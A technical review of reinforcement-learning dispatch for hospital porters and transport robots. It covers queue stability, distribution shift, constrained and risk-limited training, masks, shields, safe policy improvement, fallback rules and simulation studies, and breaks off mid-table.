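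A written priority rule works the same way with 30 jobs waiting as with three. A neural network trained on shorter queues estimates the value of a queue of 30 by extending the pattern it learned, and the estimate can be badly wrong. If no new requests come in, $n$ ten-minute jobs done one after another wait a total of $5n(n-1)$ minutes, which is 100 minutes for 5 jobs, 450 for 10 and 4,350 for 30. A network that had learned only from queues of 5 to 10 jobs, and continued the trend in a straight line, would estimate 1,850 minutes for 30 jobs.

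Such an error does harm when it favours one assignment over another, for example by understating the harm of letting an already long routine queue grow. If the error is the same for every assignment being compared, their ranking does not change, so the decision is unaffected.

Designers can reduce the problem by deliberately training the network on long queues. Wang, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization for Scheduling in Queueing Networks*, drew a million artificial states with 0 to 100 jobs in each queue and trained their networks to imitate a written rule on those states before starting reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning still mostly visits the queue lengths that its own policy produces, so it may not improve decisions for long queues and could make them worse.

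### Whether learned control keeps queues stable

A policy is stable if queues keep returning to a moderate length instead of growing without limit. Stability is a minimum requirement, since a stable queue can still be far too long, but learned policies have often failed to meet it.

Ayesta, Foss and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the instability of local learning algorithms* that a program that learns while operating can fail even when a simple stable policy exists. Their result covers a version of Q-learning with two queues and two possible actions. The program keeps separate estimates for every combination of queue lengths, and all of them start out equal. The first time a combination occurs, the program has no data on it and picks an action using its starting probabilities. If those probabilities let the queues grow, the queues keep reaching new lengths, where the program again chooses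 with its starting probabilities. The data it gathered on short queues doesn't help, because the queues may never be short again.

In 1,000 simulated runs, the queues under Q-learning kept growing, while those under a policy that always took the better action levelled off. Changing the step size or the cost made no visible difference. The example is rather artificial, since jobs leave at a rate of 10.8 when one queue is empty and 0.45 when neither is. A neural network may also avoid this problem because it shares what it learns between similar states. The theorem applies most directly to a hospital whose dispatcher keeps learning in service, and least to one that trains a policy in a simulator and then freezes it.

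Training in a simulator can also fail. For the benchmark *QGym*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) tested written rules and several versions of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) on 20 simulated queueing problems. Standard PPO stabilised none of them. On a small network of three queues and two servers, the average number of jobs was about 8,600 under standard PPO, compared with 15 to 19 under the written rules. Adding a mask that stops the policy from assigning a server to an empty queue reduced the average to 15.4. With this mask, PPO won 77% of its pairwise comparisons with the rules.

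The largest problem tested was a model of a real hospital with eight specialties and 497 beds in 11 wards. The masked version's queue averaged about 23,000, compared with about 440 for the best of the written rules. A queue of 23,000 was probably still growing when the simulation ended. This test is two years old and involved assigning beds, but a large porter team also has many servers with partly overlapping skills.

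Wang and colleagues got better results in 2026, on networks with 2 to 27 queues and mostly at a load of 0.9. Their best method averaged 15.2 jobs on the small network, compared with 17.0 for the better of two written rules, and 69.3 compared with 71.3 on the largest. On one network it did slightly worse than the better rule. PPO with the same preliminary imitation was also competitive, so the starting policy seems to matter a lot. *Processing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also started from a stable policy, because a randomly initialised one could let the queues grow.

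Wang and colleagues also proved that a safeguard keeps the average queue finite as long as every server's load is below 1. The learned policy makes the decisions while the total number of jobs is at or below a threshold, and a written rule called back-pressure takes over above it. For jobs that end on delivery, back-pressure serves the queue with the largest product of length and service rate. The guarantee holds almost regardless of what the learned policy does below the threshold. The proof assumes that arrival rates do not change and that each queue belongs to a single server, and a finite average queue may still mean hours of waiting. The trained policies appeared stable in their experiments, so they set no threshold and did not test the safeguard.

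### Experiments with a change of conditions

A hospital that uses a fixed policy needs to know how that policy performs at loads it was not trained on. Good results at several loads do not show this if a new policy was trained for each one. *Queueing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reported PPO policies that beat all the best known rules and seemed robust as networks and loads varied. That appears to be a claim about the training method, which needed little adjustment from one problem to the next, rather than about any single trained policy.

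*Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (2022) tested this more directly by comparing a Q-network with a generalised c-mu rule, which takes account of how long the oldest job of each type has waited. Under the training conditions, the network's average cost was about 2% lower than the rule's (1,869 against 1,904). The researchers then made arrivals rise gradually, jump suddenly or go up and down in cycles, and slowed service, alone or together with rising arrivals. The rule was more robust to these changes, even though it kept using the original service rates.

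Simple rules are not always robust. The same researchers estimated how far conditions would have to change before the average cost reached about twice the network's normal level. The estimate for first come, first served was 0.11, less than half the network's 0.23, while the estimate for the generalised c-mu rule was 0.24. By this measure, the network was only slightly more fragile than the c-mu rule.

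Other results are also fairly favourable to learning. In the echo laboratory, Sun and colleagues moved their trained policy to changed environments without retraining it, and it still did about as well as one of the written rules. But it did not beat the rules overall and was worse on end-of-day overruns. *REACH* (2025) tested a learned scheduler for computing jobs on unfamiliar workloads. It completed 50% of tasks when they came in bursts and up to 62% otherwise, with no sudden collapse. The scheduler also met more than 98.5% of deadlines, but that figure can only refer to completed tasks, since up to half were never completed. A hospital could not judge porters by a measure that leaves out unfinished jobs.

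None of these experiments involved hospital transport, but they suggest that an advantage of a few per cent in training conditions is weak evidence that a learned policy will do better during a surge.

### Detecting a shift

The simplest alarm is a control chart, which plots a quantity over time and signals when it leaves its normal range. In the one-porter case, about 38 requests arrive in an eight-hour shift, with a standard deviation of 6. A common threshold is three standard deviations above the mean, here 57 requests. After a 15% rise in demand, the average is 44 and each shift has about a 1-in-40 chance of setting off the alarm, so detection takes nearly two weeks on average. A cumulative chart, which adds up small excesses over successive shifts, would detect the rise in about four days with a similar rate of false alarms. By then, most of the harm to routine waits has built up.

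Larger hospitals can detect a rise in requests sooner. At about 360 requests a day, roughly the figure in the Freiburg record, the simple chart would detect it in two or three days if daily counts followed a Poisson distribution. Real counts vary more because of weekends, clinic schedules and holidays, so the chart needs wider limits or a separate normal range for each kind of day.

A chart of total requests can't detect the last two changes in the table, slower journeys and relabelled requests. Slower journeys show up in job times, and they show up sooner if the hospital charts each route separately, because a broken lift affects only trips between floors. Relabelling doesn't change the number of requests or the overall mean wait, but it doubles the number of urgent requests. A chart of urgent requests would usually show the change within two or three shifts.

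Checks on inputs are faster, because a program can run them before every decision. It can look for a ward code that did not exist in training, a porter without a recorded skill, or more waiting jobs than the policy ever saw. These checks detect unfamiliar situations, not harm, so some alarms will come from harmless changes such as a renamed ward. They also miss changes that affect the results of a decision but not its inputs, such as a lift slowing down without anyone recording it.

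Rollout uses predicted requests to compare assignments, so forecast error is the natural measure for it. The program can compare the number of requests it predicted each hour with the number that came in, and Garces and colleagues' method gives predictions less weight as these errors grow. But if the forecast covers only requests, its errors stay small when porters are off sick and won't reveal the staff shortage.

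Some of the delay in detecting a change comes from how outcomes are measured. A mean over completed jobs leaves out those still waiting, so it may even look good at the start of a surge. Charting the age of the oldest open request avoids this. An operation postponed because of a late transfer may appear only in the theatre's records, and staff may never link it to the transfer.

### Retraining, broader training or a written rule

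Retraining fits the policy to the new conditions, but the hospital must first collect enough data about them, and an influenza surge may end before it does. If a corridor closes, correcting the simulator and retraining the policy in it can be quicker than collecting data, provided that someone knows the new journey times. Records made after wards have begun relabelling requests as urgent are poor training data, because the resulting policy would treat half of all requests as urgent. Every retrained policy also needs a new inspection.

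A policy that keeps learning during use would avoid separate rounds of retraining, but it may adapt too slowly for a surge. *Demonstration of effective UCB-based routing in skill-based queues on real-world data* (2025) tested a program that learns while it assigns customers to servers. After sudden surges, it took longer than the benchmark policies to return to its earlier performance. The researchers thought fixing this would require better tuning, so the slow recovery may not be a flaw of all such methods.

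Another approach is to train the policy from the outset on many simulated hospitals with different request rates, journey times and numbers of porters, so that it is ready before conditions change. But someone has to choose the range of scenarios, and *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* describes choosing the size of the shift in a principled way as a longstanding open problem. If the range is too narrow, it may not cover the change that occurs, but if it is too wide, the policy may hold porters in reserve for emergencies that never come and provide worse service on ordinary days. The simulator will also leave out staff relabelling requests unless its designers include that behaviour.

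Going back to a written rule needs no new data, and people can predict what the rule will do. But the hospital loses whatever the learned policy gained, and the queue may already be long when the rule takes over. The rule can also perform poorly. In one of Wang and colleagues' networks, a flexible server can serve two queues and a second server can serve only one of them. The c-mu rule always sends the flexible server to the queue with the costlier jobs, however long the other queue gets, and its average cost was 184. The average cost was 44 under MaxWeight, a rule that also accounts for queue length. A hospital should therefore test its fallback rule under the same changes as the learned policy.

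None of these options adds porter time. Once jobs arrive as fast as the porters can complete them, the queue will grow whatever order the jobs are done in, and someone has to bring in more staff or decide which jobs can be dropped.

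## Limits and fallback rules built around a learned policy

A designer does not have to put everything that matters into one reward. The program can maximise the reward while keeping a separate cost, such as the number of late urgent jobs, below a fixed limit. This model is a constrained Markov decision process:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d.$$

Here $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $J_C(\pi)$ is its expected total cost over a period such as a week, and $d$ is the limit on that cost. If each late urgent job adds 1 to the cost, a hospital that has 500 urgent jobs a week and accepts 1% of them being late would set $d=5$.

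Training usually turns the limit into a penalty. The program maximises $J_R(\pi)-\lambda(J_C(\pi)-d)$, raising $\lambda$ while the average cost $J_C(\pi)$ is above the limit $d$ and lowering it when the cost is below. $\lambda$ works like the weight on an urgent patient's minutes, except that the program finds its size. Because the program adjusts $\lambda$ using only the average cost, five late jobs in a single night have the same effect on it as five spread over a week, although the single night is far more dangerous.

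### Limits on the worst shifts

A stricter limit can cap the share of shifts that go badly. Another option is to limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over a chosen share of the worst cases. The table compares the limits for 21 eight-hour shifts a week, with about 24 urgent jobs per shift.

| Pattern of late urgent jobs | Late per week | Shifts with more than 2 late | Average of the worst 10% of shifts |
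|---|---|---|---|
| One in each of five shifts | 5 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Five in one night every week | 5 | 4.8% | 2.4 |
| 25 in one night every five weeks | 5 | 1.0% | 2.4 |

A rule that at most 5% of shifts may have more than two late jobs permits all three patterns, and it rates a disastrous night every five weeks as better than a bad night every week. A CVaR limit of 2 rejects both clustered patterns but doesn't distinguish between them, because CVaR is an average. Averaging over only the worst 1% of shifts would separate them, giving 5 late jobs for the weekly pattern and 24 for the five-week one. However, 1% of a year's shifts is only 11, so the hospital would have little data for checking such a limit.

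The CVaR limit is stricter when both limits use the same numbers. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that a policy whose worst 5% of cases average less than 2 cannot exceed 2 in more than 5% of cases.

Training a policy under a limit does not guarantee that the policy will meet it. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tested five standard algorithms designed to limit average cost on three simulated navigation tasks, with a limit of 25 per run. In the worst tenth of runs, the cost averaged 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Most of the policies also exceeded the limit on average. One algorithm kept its average cost to 19, but it earned little reward and its worst runs still averaged 139.

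Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter kinds of limit on a task with many hazards. The reward collapsed before the worst runs came within the limit. In simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods met the tail limit and kept their reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this works when a policy can reliably produce runs that are both safe and successful. In a hospital, whether a policy can do this probably depends on staffing. If too few trained porters are working on a bad night to cover the urgent jobs, a tighter limit cannot make those jobs punctual, and training the policy to meet that limit may worsen service on ordinary nights.

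### Masks and shields

Some assignments should never happen, however much they would shorten the queue. A mask removes them before the policy chooses. *Physics-Informed Multi-Agent Coordination for Hospital Patient Flow Optimization* (2026) gives the formula for a policy that moves patients between wards:

$$\pi_{\text{safe}}(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,I(a)}{\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)\,I(a')}$$

The mask $I(a)$ is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one. Suppose a patient on a monitor needs a transfer, and the policy gives porters A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If A has no training for monitored patients, the mask sets A's probability to 0 and rescales the others proportionally, to 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* (2025) distinguishes a mask from a shield, which acts slightly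 later by letting the policy choose and then correcting a forbidden choice. Other researchers use "shield" for both.

A correct mask ensures that the program never pairs a request marked "monitored" with a porter whose record lacks the training. It can still allow an unsafe pairing if a nurse forgot to tick the box, or if a porter's certificate lapsed and nobody updated the record. The mask for patient flow forbids moves that break triage guidelines or have no precedent in past care. Precedent is a weak guide to safety because relying on it blocks sound new routes and may allow old mistakes that the guidelines don't cover.

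Many risks are a matter of probability, such as the chance that a distant porter arrives late. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield for such risks from records. For each action, their method estimates the probability of every possible next state and puts a margin around the estimate:

$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

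where $N$ is the number of times the records contain the action in that state, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the true probability lies outside the margin. The shield then assumes the worst probabilities within the margins and blocks any action whose risk of leading to an unsafe state is above a threshold.

If an assignment was late in 5% of recorded cases and $\delta=0.001$, the true rate could be as high as 24% with 100 records, 11% with 1,000, and 7% with 10,000. A shield with a 10% threshold would allow the assignment only if the hospital had at least about 1,500 records of it in the same situation. The shield also checks each decision without counting risks already taken, so the total risk of a series of allowed assignments can exceed the threshold.

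Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on four toy problems, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. Shielded policies did better than unshielded ones when data were scarce, especially in the worst 1% of repeats, and performed about as well when data were plentiful. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, the shielded policies trained on little data avoided the holes but never reached the other side. A dispatch policy could likewise satisfy a shield by leaving patients where they are, unless the shield counts a long wait as unsafe.

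### A maximum wait, and what to do when nothing is permitted

A mask can also apply a maximum-wait rule. For example, once a job has waited 60 minutes, the mask removes every other job from the choices of the next qualified porter who comes free. This would keep a patient from being passed over indefinitely for a steady stream of specimen runs. But the rule guarantees only priority, not a pickup time. If the only qualified porter leaves on a 30-minute trip at minute 59, the patient waits 89 minutes. If several jobs are overdue at once, some may also have to wait for others.

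A rule that puts routine jobs ahead of urgent patients after a 60-minute wait can do harm when the hospital is overloaded. In the one-porter case, a 15% rise in demand brought the mean routine wait to 149 minutes, so many routine jobs would go ahead of urgent patients. The hospital can prevent this by ranking overdue jobs by urgency, but then routine jobs would again have no firm limit on their wait.

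Safeguards can also contradict each other. If a monitored patient passes the maximum wait while no trained porter is on duty, one rule requires a pickup and another forbids every porter. All the $I(a)$ in the mask's formula are then 0, and the program divides by zero. Designers have to decide in advance what the system should do in such cases. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a car whose safety layer removes dangerous lane changes and switches to adaptive cruise control if no safe one remains. When no action meets the threshold in Galesloot and colleagues' method, the shield permits the action that comes closest, along with any others about as good. That is reasonable for an estimated risk, but for a missing qualification it could mean sending an untrained porter. A hospital needs one action that is always permitted, such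 as holding the job and alerting a named member of staff. The patient still waits, but the staff member can send a nurse.

### Departing from the baseline only where data are plentiful

Masks depend on someone knowing beforehand what is dangerous. Safe policy improvement needs less of this knowledge, because it keeps the baseline's behaviour where there are few records. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduced SPIBB, a well-known algorithm for doing this.

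1. Count how often the records contain each action in each state. In one state, human dispatchers sent the nearest porter 280 times, sent the second nearest 100 times, and held the job for a returning porter 20 times.
2. Mark every action with too low a count as uncertain. With a threshold of 50, only holding the job is uncertain.
3. Use the records to estimate each action's average reward and the probabilities of the next states, and calculate the action values from these.
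4. Copy the baseline's probability for each uncertain action, here 5% for holding the job. Give the remaining 95% to whichever other action has the highest estimated value.
5. Recalculate the values under the changed policy, and repeat until the policy stops changing.

If sending the second-nearest porter has the higher value, the new policy does so 95% of the time and still holds the job 5% of the time. The guarantee has the form

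$$\Pr\big(J(\pi_{\text{new}})\ge J(\pi_{\text{base}})-\zeta\big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

so with high probability, the new policy is at most $\zeta$ worse than the baseline. "Safe" means nothing more than this. Galesloot and colleagues point out that the method simply assumes a safe baseline, and their version applies the shield to the baseline as well.

Because of the copying step, SPIBB can find improvements only where past decisions varied in similar situations. If the old software always sent the nearest porter, the records contain no other action, and SPIBB copies the old rule exactly.

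A meaningful guarantee also requires an enormous amount of data. Laroche and colleagues start from an earlier formula for how many records are needed of every action in every state. Their first test was a grid of 25 squares with four moves, where the baseline scores 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. For a permitted loss of 0.1 at 95% confidence, the formula requires about 8 million records of each move in each square. In practice, researchers choose a much lower threshold by hand. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) used thresholds of 200 and 1,000 records for a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors, with permitted losses of about 41 and 19 points respectively.

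The experiments are more encouraging than the guarantee. Laroche and colleagues repeated the grid test 100,000 times for each setting. Ordinary learning from records improved on the baseline on average but sometimes produced very poor policies, even from large datasets, because it relied on moves that appeared only once or twice in the records. SPIBB largely avoided such policies, and even its worst 1% rarely fell below the baseline.

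Engelen and colleagues pooled records of actions known to share the same probabilities, which cut the data needed in some tasks by a factor of about 100. A hospital might pool delays at one lift across all the porters who use it. But a wrong estimate then affects every pooled decision, and their worst runs performed worse than the old policy.

A hospital can also apply the same caution to a whole policy. *SNPL* (2025) describes a method that tests candidate policies on several outcomes and returns the baseline unless at least one candidate passes every test with high confidence. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses the baseline for cases where the learned policy is uncertain. On synthetic data, the chance of ending up with a policy worse than the baseline stayed at or below 5%.

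### When the fallback rule takes over

These safeguards leave the learned policy in charge, whereas a fallback rule replaces it, at least for a while, so the hospital has to define what triggers the switch. Some signals justify switching immediately: the policy doesn't respond within a few seconds, the feed of porter locations stops, a request contains a ward code that is new to the policy, or the queue passes a set length. A drift in a weekly chart is too slow and uncertain for an automatic switch and should lead to a review, as should a rise in the number of decisions that dispatchers override.

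The queue threshold also determines how much the learned policy is used. In the one-porter case, the shares of time with at least a given number of jobs, counting the one in progress, are as follows.

| Rule takes over at | Time under the rule, normal load | Time under the rule, 15% more work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 jobs | 11% | 43% |
| 20 jobs | 1.2% | 19% |
| 30 jobs | 0.12% | 8% |

These shares apply as long as neither policy leaves the porter idle or chooses jobs by their length. A low threshold protects against strange decisions when the queue is long, but it also puts the fallback rule in control during the hours when good dispatch would help most. Control should return to the learned policy at a shorter queue length than the one that triggered the switch, for example 15 after a switch at 20. Otherwise the two methods would alternate every few minutes and undo each other's plans.

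In *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026) describe a program that uses the learned policy's own value estimate and a random number to choose, at every step, between the learned action and the fallback's. They prove that if the fallback brings a system into a target region and keeps it there, the combination also does so under certain assumptions. Tests on four simulated control tasks supported this, but the condition on the fallback doesn't fit a hospital queue, because random arrivals will eventually push the queue past any fixed length. The method also doesn't prevent safety violations along the way, such as an urgent patient being moved late. The older Simplex design, which they compare with their own, addresses such violations by switching to a certified backup when a monitor predicts a loss of safety.

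In both designs, the guarantee comes from the fallback. In queueing, *Intervention-Assisted Policy Gradient Methods for Online Stochastic Queuing Network Optimization* (2024) likewise assumes a known stable policy, such as MaxWeight, that can intervene during learning. It cautions that a stable policy may be far from optimal.

Some jobs will be under way when the fallback takes over. A porter who is already with a patient should finish the trip. A porter on the way to a pickup should normally continue too, since turning back wastes the distance already walked, unless the assignment breaks a skill rule. The fallback can reassign all other jobs and porters, including porters whom the learned policy was holding in reserve. It must keep each job's original request time, or every maximum wait will start again. Robots still need staff to load them and receive their deliveries. In Siwek and Świetlicka's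 simulation, loading and receiving are separate tasks in the porters' queue, and a fallback that dropped them would leave robots waiting outside wards with specimens on board.

An automatic fallback doesn't help if the server or network fails, because the learned policy and the fallback rule both stop. Staff then have to dispatch by telephone, using a recent printed list of open jobs. They also need practice, because a dispatcher could otherwise work for years without assigning a job by hand. With a threshold of 30 jobs in the one-porter case, the rule takes over for about 11 hours a year, and even then a program applies it. Regular manual sessions, first in quiet hours and later in busy ones, would maintain the skill and show whether the printed list and telephone numbers are usable.

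### Whether enough is left to learn

Together, these limits may leave the learned policy little to decide. The mask removes some assignments, the maximum wait forces others, SPIBB copies the baseline in unusual situations, and the fallback takes over when queues are long. The remaining decisions are mostly routine ones at ordinary hours, when a good rule already does well. Wang and colleagues achieved their modest gains over written rules without a queue threshold, so adding a fallback might remove some of those gains.

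Safeguards differ in how much they reduce performance. Siwek and Świetlicka tested the conditions in their hand-written robot controller in a simulation of hospital transport. With all the conditions in place, 7.25% of requests were late or incomplete. Removing the robot reserve lowered this to 7.12%, removing the allowance for busy lifts lowered it to 7.17%, and removing the condition on the porters' queue lowered it to 7.20%. The condition on charging and cleaning stations never blocked an assignment, so it did not reduce performance, but the simulation also did not test whether it would help. These reductions are small, although a learned policy might lose more because it could find better uses for the forbidden actions.

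A restriction can make learning work. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, the mask that kept the policy from serving empty queues did this. Imitating a stable rule before training also helped a great deal, but without the mask the policy still did not perform as well as the written rules.

So the objection is strong against a low fallback threshold but weak against a mask for porters' skills. A hospital can settle it for its own case by simulating the learned policy and the baseline rule with the same mask and maximum wait, then comparing the results and counting how often the two choose differently. If they rarely do, or if the difference in waits is too small for a ward to notice, the hospital should use the rule, because staff can predict what it will do.

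## Simulation studies of learned dispatch for hospital transport

Lundström and Hedberg (2018), at Uppsala University in Sweden, ran an early test of learned dispatch in a hospital. In *Coordinating transportation services in a hospital environment using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a deep Q-network (a Q-network with several layers) and compared it with a program that chose at random, one based on linear regression, and one they called a "smart" agent. The network learned to help with the transport work, but on the hardest task it did not beat linear regression, which only adds up the features of a situation using fixed weights.

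Training was also unstable on the more complex tasks. Lundström and Hedberg thought a double Q-network might help. The ordinary update uses the highest estimated value in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose three assignments are each worth −10, and the network estimates −8, −10 and −12. The update uses −8, so the next state looks 2 points better than it is, and the error spreads to the states before it. A double Q-network chooses the assignment with one network and takes its value from another, which is less likely to overestimate the same assignment.

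The thesis is eight years old, so its results are weak evidence of what current methods can do. Linear regression is still a sensible baseline, though, because it is quick to fit and people can read its weights.

KIK_Dispo is a German project on a learning dispatcher. A notice about it in a hospital-management magazine, kma's *KRANKENHAUSLOGISTIK* (2020), promised that artificial intelligence would let hospitals know today what is coming tomorrow. Bredehorn and Müller-Reichardt (2023) presented the project's results at a hospital-logistics congress in Leipzig. The record of their talk lists transport dispatch and staff resources among its subjects but gives no measurements, so it is not evidence that a learned dispatcher shortened waits.

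### Planning for robots on four Boston floors

In a much more detailed study from August 2026, Garces and colleagues simulated robot dispatch on four inpatient floors of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, each with about 25 to 30 beds. They used the hospital's records of nursing tasks from June 2024 to June 2025. Monitoring robots visit patients to measure vital signs such as blood pressure and temperature, and delivery robots bring patients medicine from a supply room. Neither kind can do the other's work. Only the delivery robots transport anything, but the reported waits cover both kinds.

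To decide how many robots a floor needs, the researchers replayed past days and added robots until every request met its deadline. Six monitoring robots and two delivery robots were enough on 99% of days. When the researchers simulated both kinds together, they had to add a third delivery robot. The resulting fleet of nine is generous, at about one robot for every three beds.

The dispatcher forecasts each patient's requests with a temporal point process, a model that uses the times and types of the patient's past events to estimate the probability of each type of event at each later moment. Adding the values of past measurements and a summary of the previous day improved forecasts of monitoring tasks but did not consistently improve forecasts of medicine deliveries, perhaps because each type of medicine appears too rarely in the records.

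When a new request comes in, the dispatcher applies rollout to one robot at a time:

1. It takes the robots that are free or will be free within two minutes, starting with the one available soonest.
2. For this robot, it lists up to 20 waiting jobs that the robot can do, giving preference to those that must start soonest to meet their deadlines. It adds the option of waiting.
3. It draws 20 possible versions of the next hour from the forecast. It simulates each option in each version, with a greedy rule making all other decisions.
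4. It chooses the option with the lowest average cost, keeps that choice fixed, and goes on to the next robot.

The greedy rule takes the most urgent job first and gives it to the suitable robot that can finish it with the least delay. It also books time slots in patient rooms and supply rooms, so two robots do not occupy the same place at once. This takes much less computation than planning every robot's full path in every hypothetical future.

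With 21 options and 20 versions of the future, one robot's decision can take 420 simulated hours. Planning jointly for nine robots with 21 options each would involve up to about 800 billion combinations, compared with 189 options if the program considers one robot at a time. But the program then fixes the first robot's choice before it considers whether a later robot would suit that job better.

The penalty for a completed job is the time by which it misses its desired completion time, and a job that can no longer meet its final deadline incurs a large penalty. A job that is still waiting incurs none, so if the simulation stopped after an hour and added up the penalties, the program could lower its total by leaving jobs undone. Before adding them up, the program therefore has the greedy rule assign all the waiting jobs, and it applies the large penalty to any that cannot be completed in time.

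### Correcting for bad forecasts

Forecasts can be wrong, so the dispatcher adjusts how much they count. In the cost, a predicted request has a weight $\lambda$ between 0.05 and 1, while a real request always has a weight of 1. Every five minutes, the program compares its predictions with the requests that came in and updates two running error scores. The score $S_{\text{over}}$ rises when predicted requests do not occur, and $S_{\text{time}}$ rises when they occur slightly earlier or later than predicted. With the settings used in the study, the weight is

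$$\lambda = 0.05 + 0.95\,e^{-4S_{\text{over}}-S_{\text{time}}}.$$

The weight falls to 0.18 if $S_{\text{over}}=0.5$ and $S_{\text{time}}=0$, but only to 0.63 if $S_{\text{over}}=0$ and $S_{\text{time}}=0.5$. The difference is deliberate, because holding back a robot for a request that never comes wastes the robot's time, whereas the robot is still useful when the request comes ten minutes late. The program keeps separate weights for different patients, and for a patient with little history it relies more on the weight of a broader group.

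Unpredicted requests do not lower the weight. Garces and colleagues argue that they do not need to, since a real request already counts in full once it arrives. As a result, though, the correction helps mainly when demand is lower than predicted. At the start of a surge, when the forecast is too low, the program keeps relying on it.

The second correction lets the program replan jobs that a robot has accepted but not started. For each job, it calculates the slack, which is the time between the earliest possible completion and the final deadline. Suppose the robots have accepted two jobs with slacks of 6 and 15 minutes. If a new request arrives with a slack of 4 minutes, the program returns both accepted jobs to the waiting list and plans all three again. If the new request had a slack of 8 minutes, the program would leave the accepted jobs as assigned. A robot that has started a job always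 finishes it.

### What the Boston dispatcher gained

The researchers tested the dispatcher on six weeks per floor: two each of unusually high, medium and unusually low demand. This gave 168 floor-days, each running from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. A floor had about 660 requests a day in the high-demand weeks and 450 in the low-demand ones.

They compared it with seven other policies. The simplest takes requests in the order they become available and sends the robot that can get there soonest. Four others use token passing, in which robots take turns choosing a job. These four differ in whether they account for deadlines and whether robots can swap unstarted jobs. Another sends idle robots towards predicted requests. The last is the greedy rule alone.

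In the high-demand weeks, the new dispatcher reduced the median daily mean wait by about 5% and the median daily 95th-percentile wait by about 10%. On the worst days, both measures fell by more than 15%. The medians fell less in medium-demand weeks (about 2% and 5%) and low-demand weeks (about 2% and 7%). The policy that sent idle robots towards predicted requests did worse than the new dispatcher. Garces and colleagues take this as a sign that acting on forecasts too directly sends robots to the wrong places.

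The mean wait past the desired completion time was 46 seconds in the high-demand weeks, so a 5% reduction saves only two or three seconds per request. The improvement in tail delay matters more. The standard deviation of the waits was 85 seconds, nearly twice the mean, so a minority of requests must have waited much longer than average.

Six of the eight policies served every request, and even the simplest rule met all the final deadlines. The other two, token-passing policies that ignored deadlines, rejected only 28 of 36,948 requests in the high-demand weeks. Because there were so many robots, the test could not show which requests a learned dispatcher would sacrifice when capacity is short, which is when a bad decision is most dangerous.

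The researchers also removed the two corrections to see what each contributed. The table gives mean waits in seconds.

| Version of the dispatcher | High demand | Medium demand | Low demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither correction | 49.25 | 34.23 | 25.65 |
| Forecast reweighting only | 49.39 | 33.70 | 25.17 |
| Reassignment only | 46.78 | 32.18 | 24.36 |
| Both | 46.01 | 31.88 | 24.28 |

Most of the improvement came from reassignment. Reweighting alone did not help at high demand, but it reduced the wait by a further 0.77 seconds when the program could also reassign jobs. Garces and colleagues explain that new weights cannot change assignments already made. Another possible reason is that forecasts in busy weeks are more often too low than too high, and the weights do not correct for this.

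The table also suggests that forecasts may have helped little on average until the dispatcher could also reassign jobs. With neither correction, the dispatcher's mean wait at high demand was 7% longer than with both, while the other policies were only about 5% behind the full version on the median day. The comparison is rough because it sets a mean against a median. Reassignment needs neither forecasts nor learning. Two of the token-passing policies could swap unstarted jobs, but the greedy rule could not. Adding the same reassignment step to the greedy rule would show how much of the gain a hospital could get from a written rule.

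Planning was slow, with a median of about two minutes per decision. Requests in this study enter the system five minutes before a robot may begin them, so the dispatcher usually has time, but an urgent specimen would not come with that notice. At 660 requests in 12 hours, one arrives every 65 seconds on average, so a program that needed two minutes for each would fall behind unless one decision covered several requests or the program ran calculations in parallel. The researchers ran the simulated futures one after another and expect parallel computing to be faster. A hospital that switched to its fallback rule whenever the policy took more than a few seconds would almost never use this dispatcher.

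### How far the test was from real use

The high-demand weeks test the dispatcher on a heavier workload but not on a changed hospital, because the training and test data come from interleaved weeks on the same four floors in the same year. On one floor, for example, the high-demand test weeks were weeks 6 and 8 of 2025, while week 7 and records from later that spring were available for training or validation. A hospital deploying a dispatcher can train it only on past records. Testing on the months after the last training record would be closer to that situation and would include more of the gradual change that causes distribution shift.

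The robots were also simulated, and they never failed. Every movement and task took the planned time, and only the arrival of requests was uncertain. The robots never waited for someone to load them or receive a delivery, and they never waited for a lift because the simulation treated each floor separately. Garces and colleagues say that later tests should include communication delays, navigation errors and interaction with people.

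All eight policies dispatched the same robots, and if loading delayed each policy equally, these omissions would not change their ranking. But the new dispatcher reassigns jobs, and a nurse who has walked to the supply room to load a robot loses time if the program sends it elsewhere. The researchers propose accounting for such disruption in future versions. The mean gain is only two or three seconds, so even a small difference in staff time between policies could outweigh it.

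### The porter time that robots need

Siwek and Świetlicka included staff support and lifts in their October 2026 simulation, which they used to test their hand-written robot rule on days from the Freiburg record. Under this rule, a request goes to a robot only if all porters are busy when the request arrives. Once a request enters the porters' queue, it stays there even if a robot becomes free a minute later.

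In the main experiment with their first model, the researchers scheduled 17 porters in three shifts to cover the day. They chose this roster because it met their punctuality targets without robots. They then added robots and ran 30 simulations of 30 days each.

| Robots added | Late or incomplete requests | Urgent requests late or incomplete | Porter time spent on robots (minutes per 100 beds per day) |
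|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.60% | 3.79% | 0 |
| 1 | 6.83% | 4.21% | 29 |
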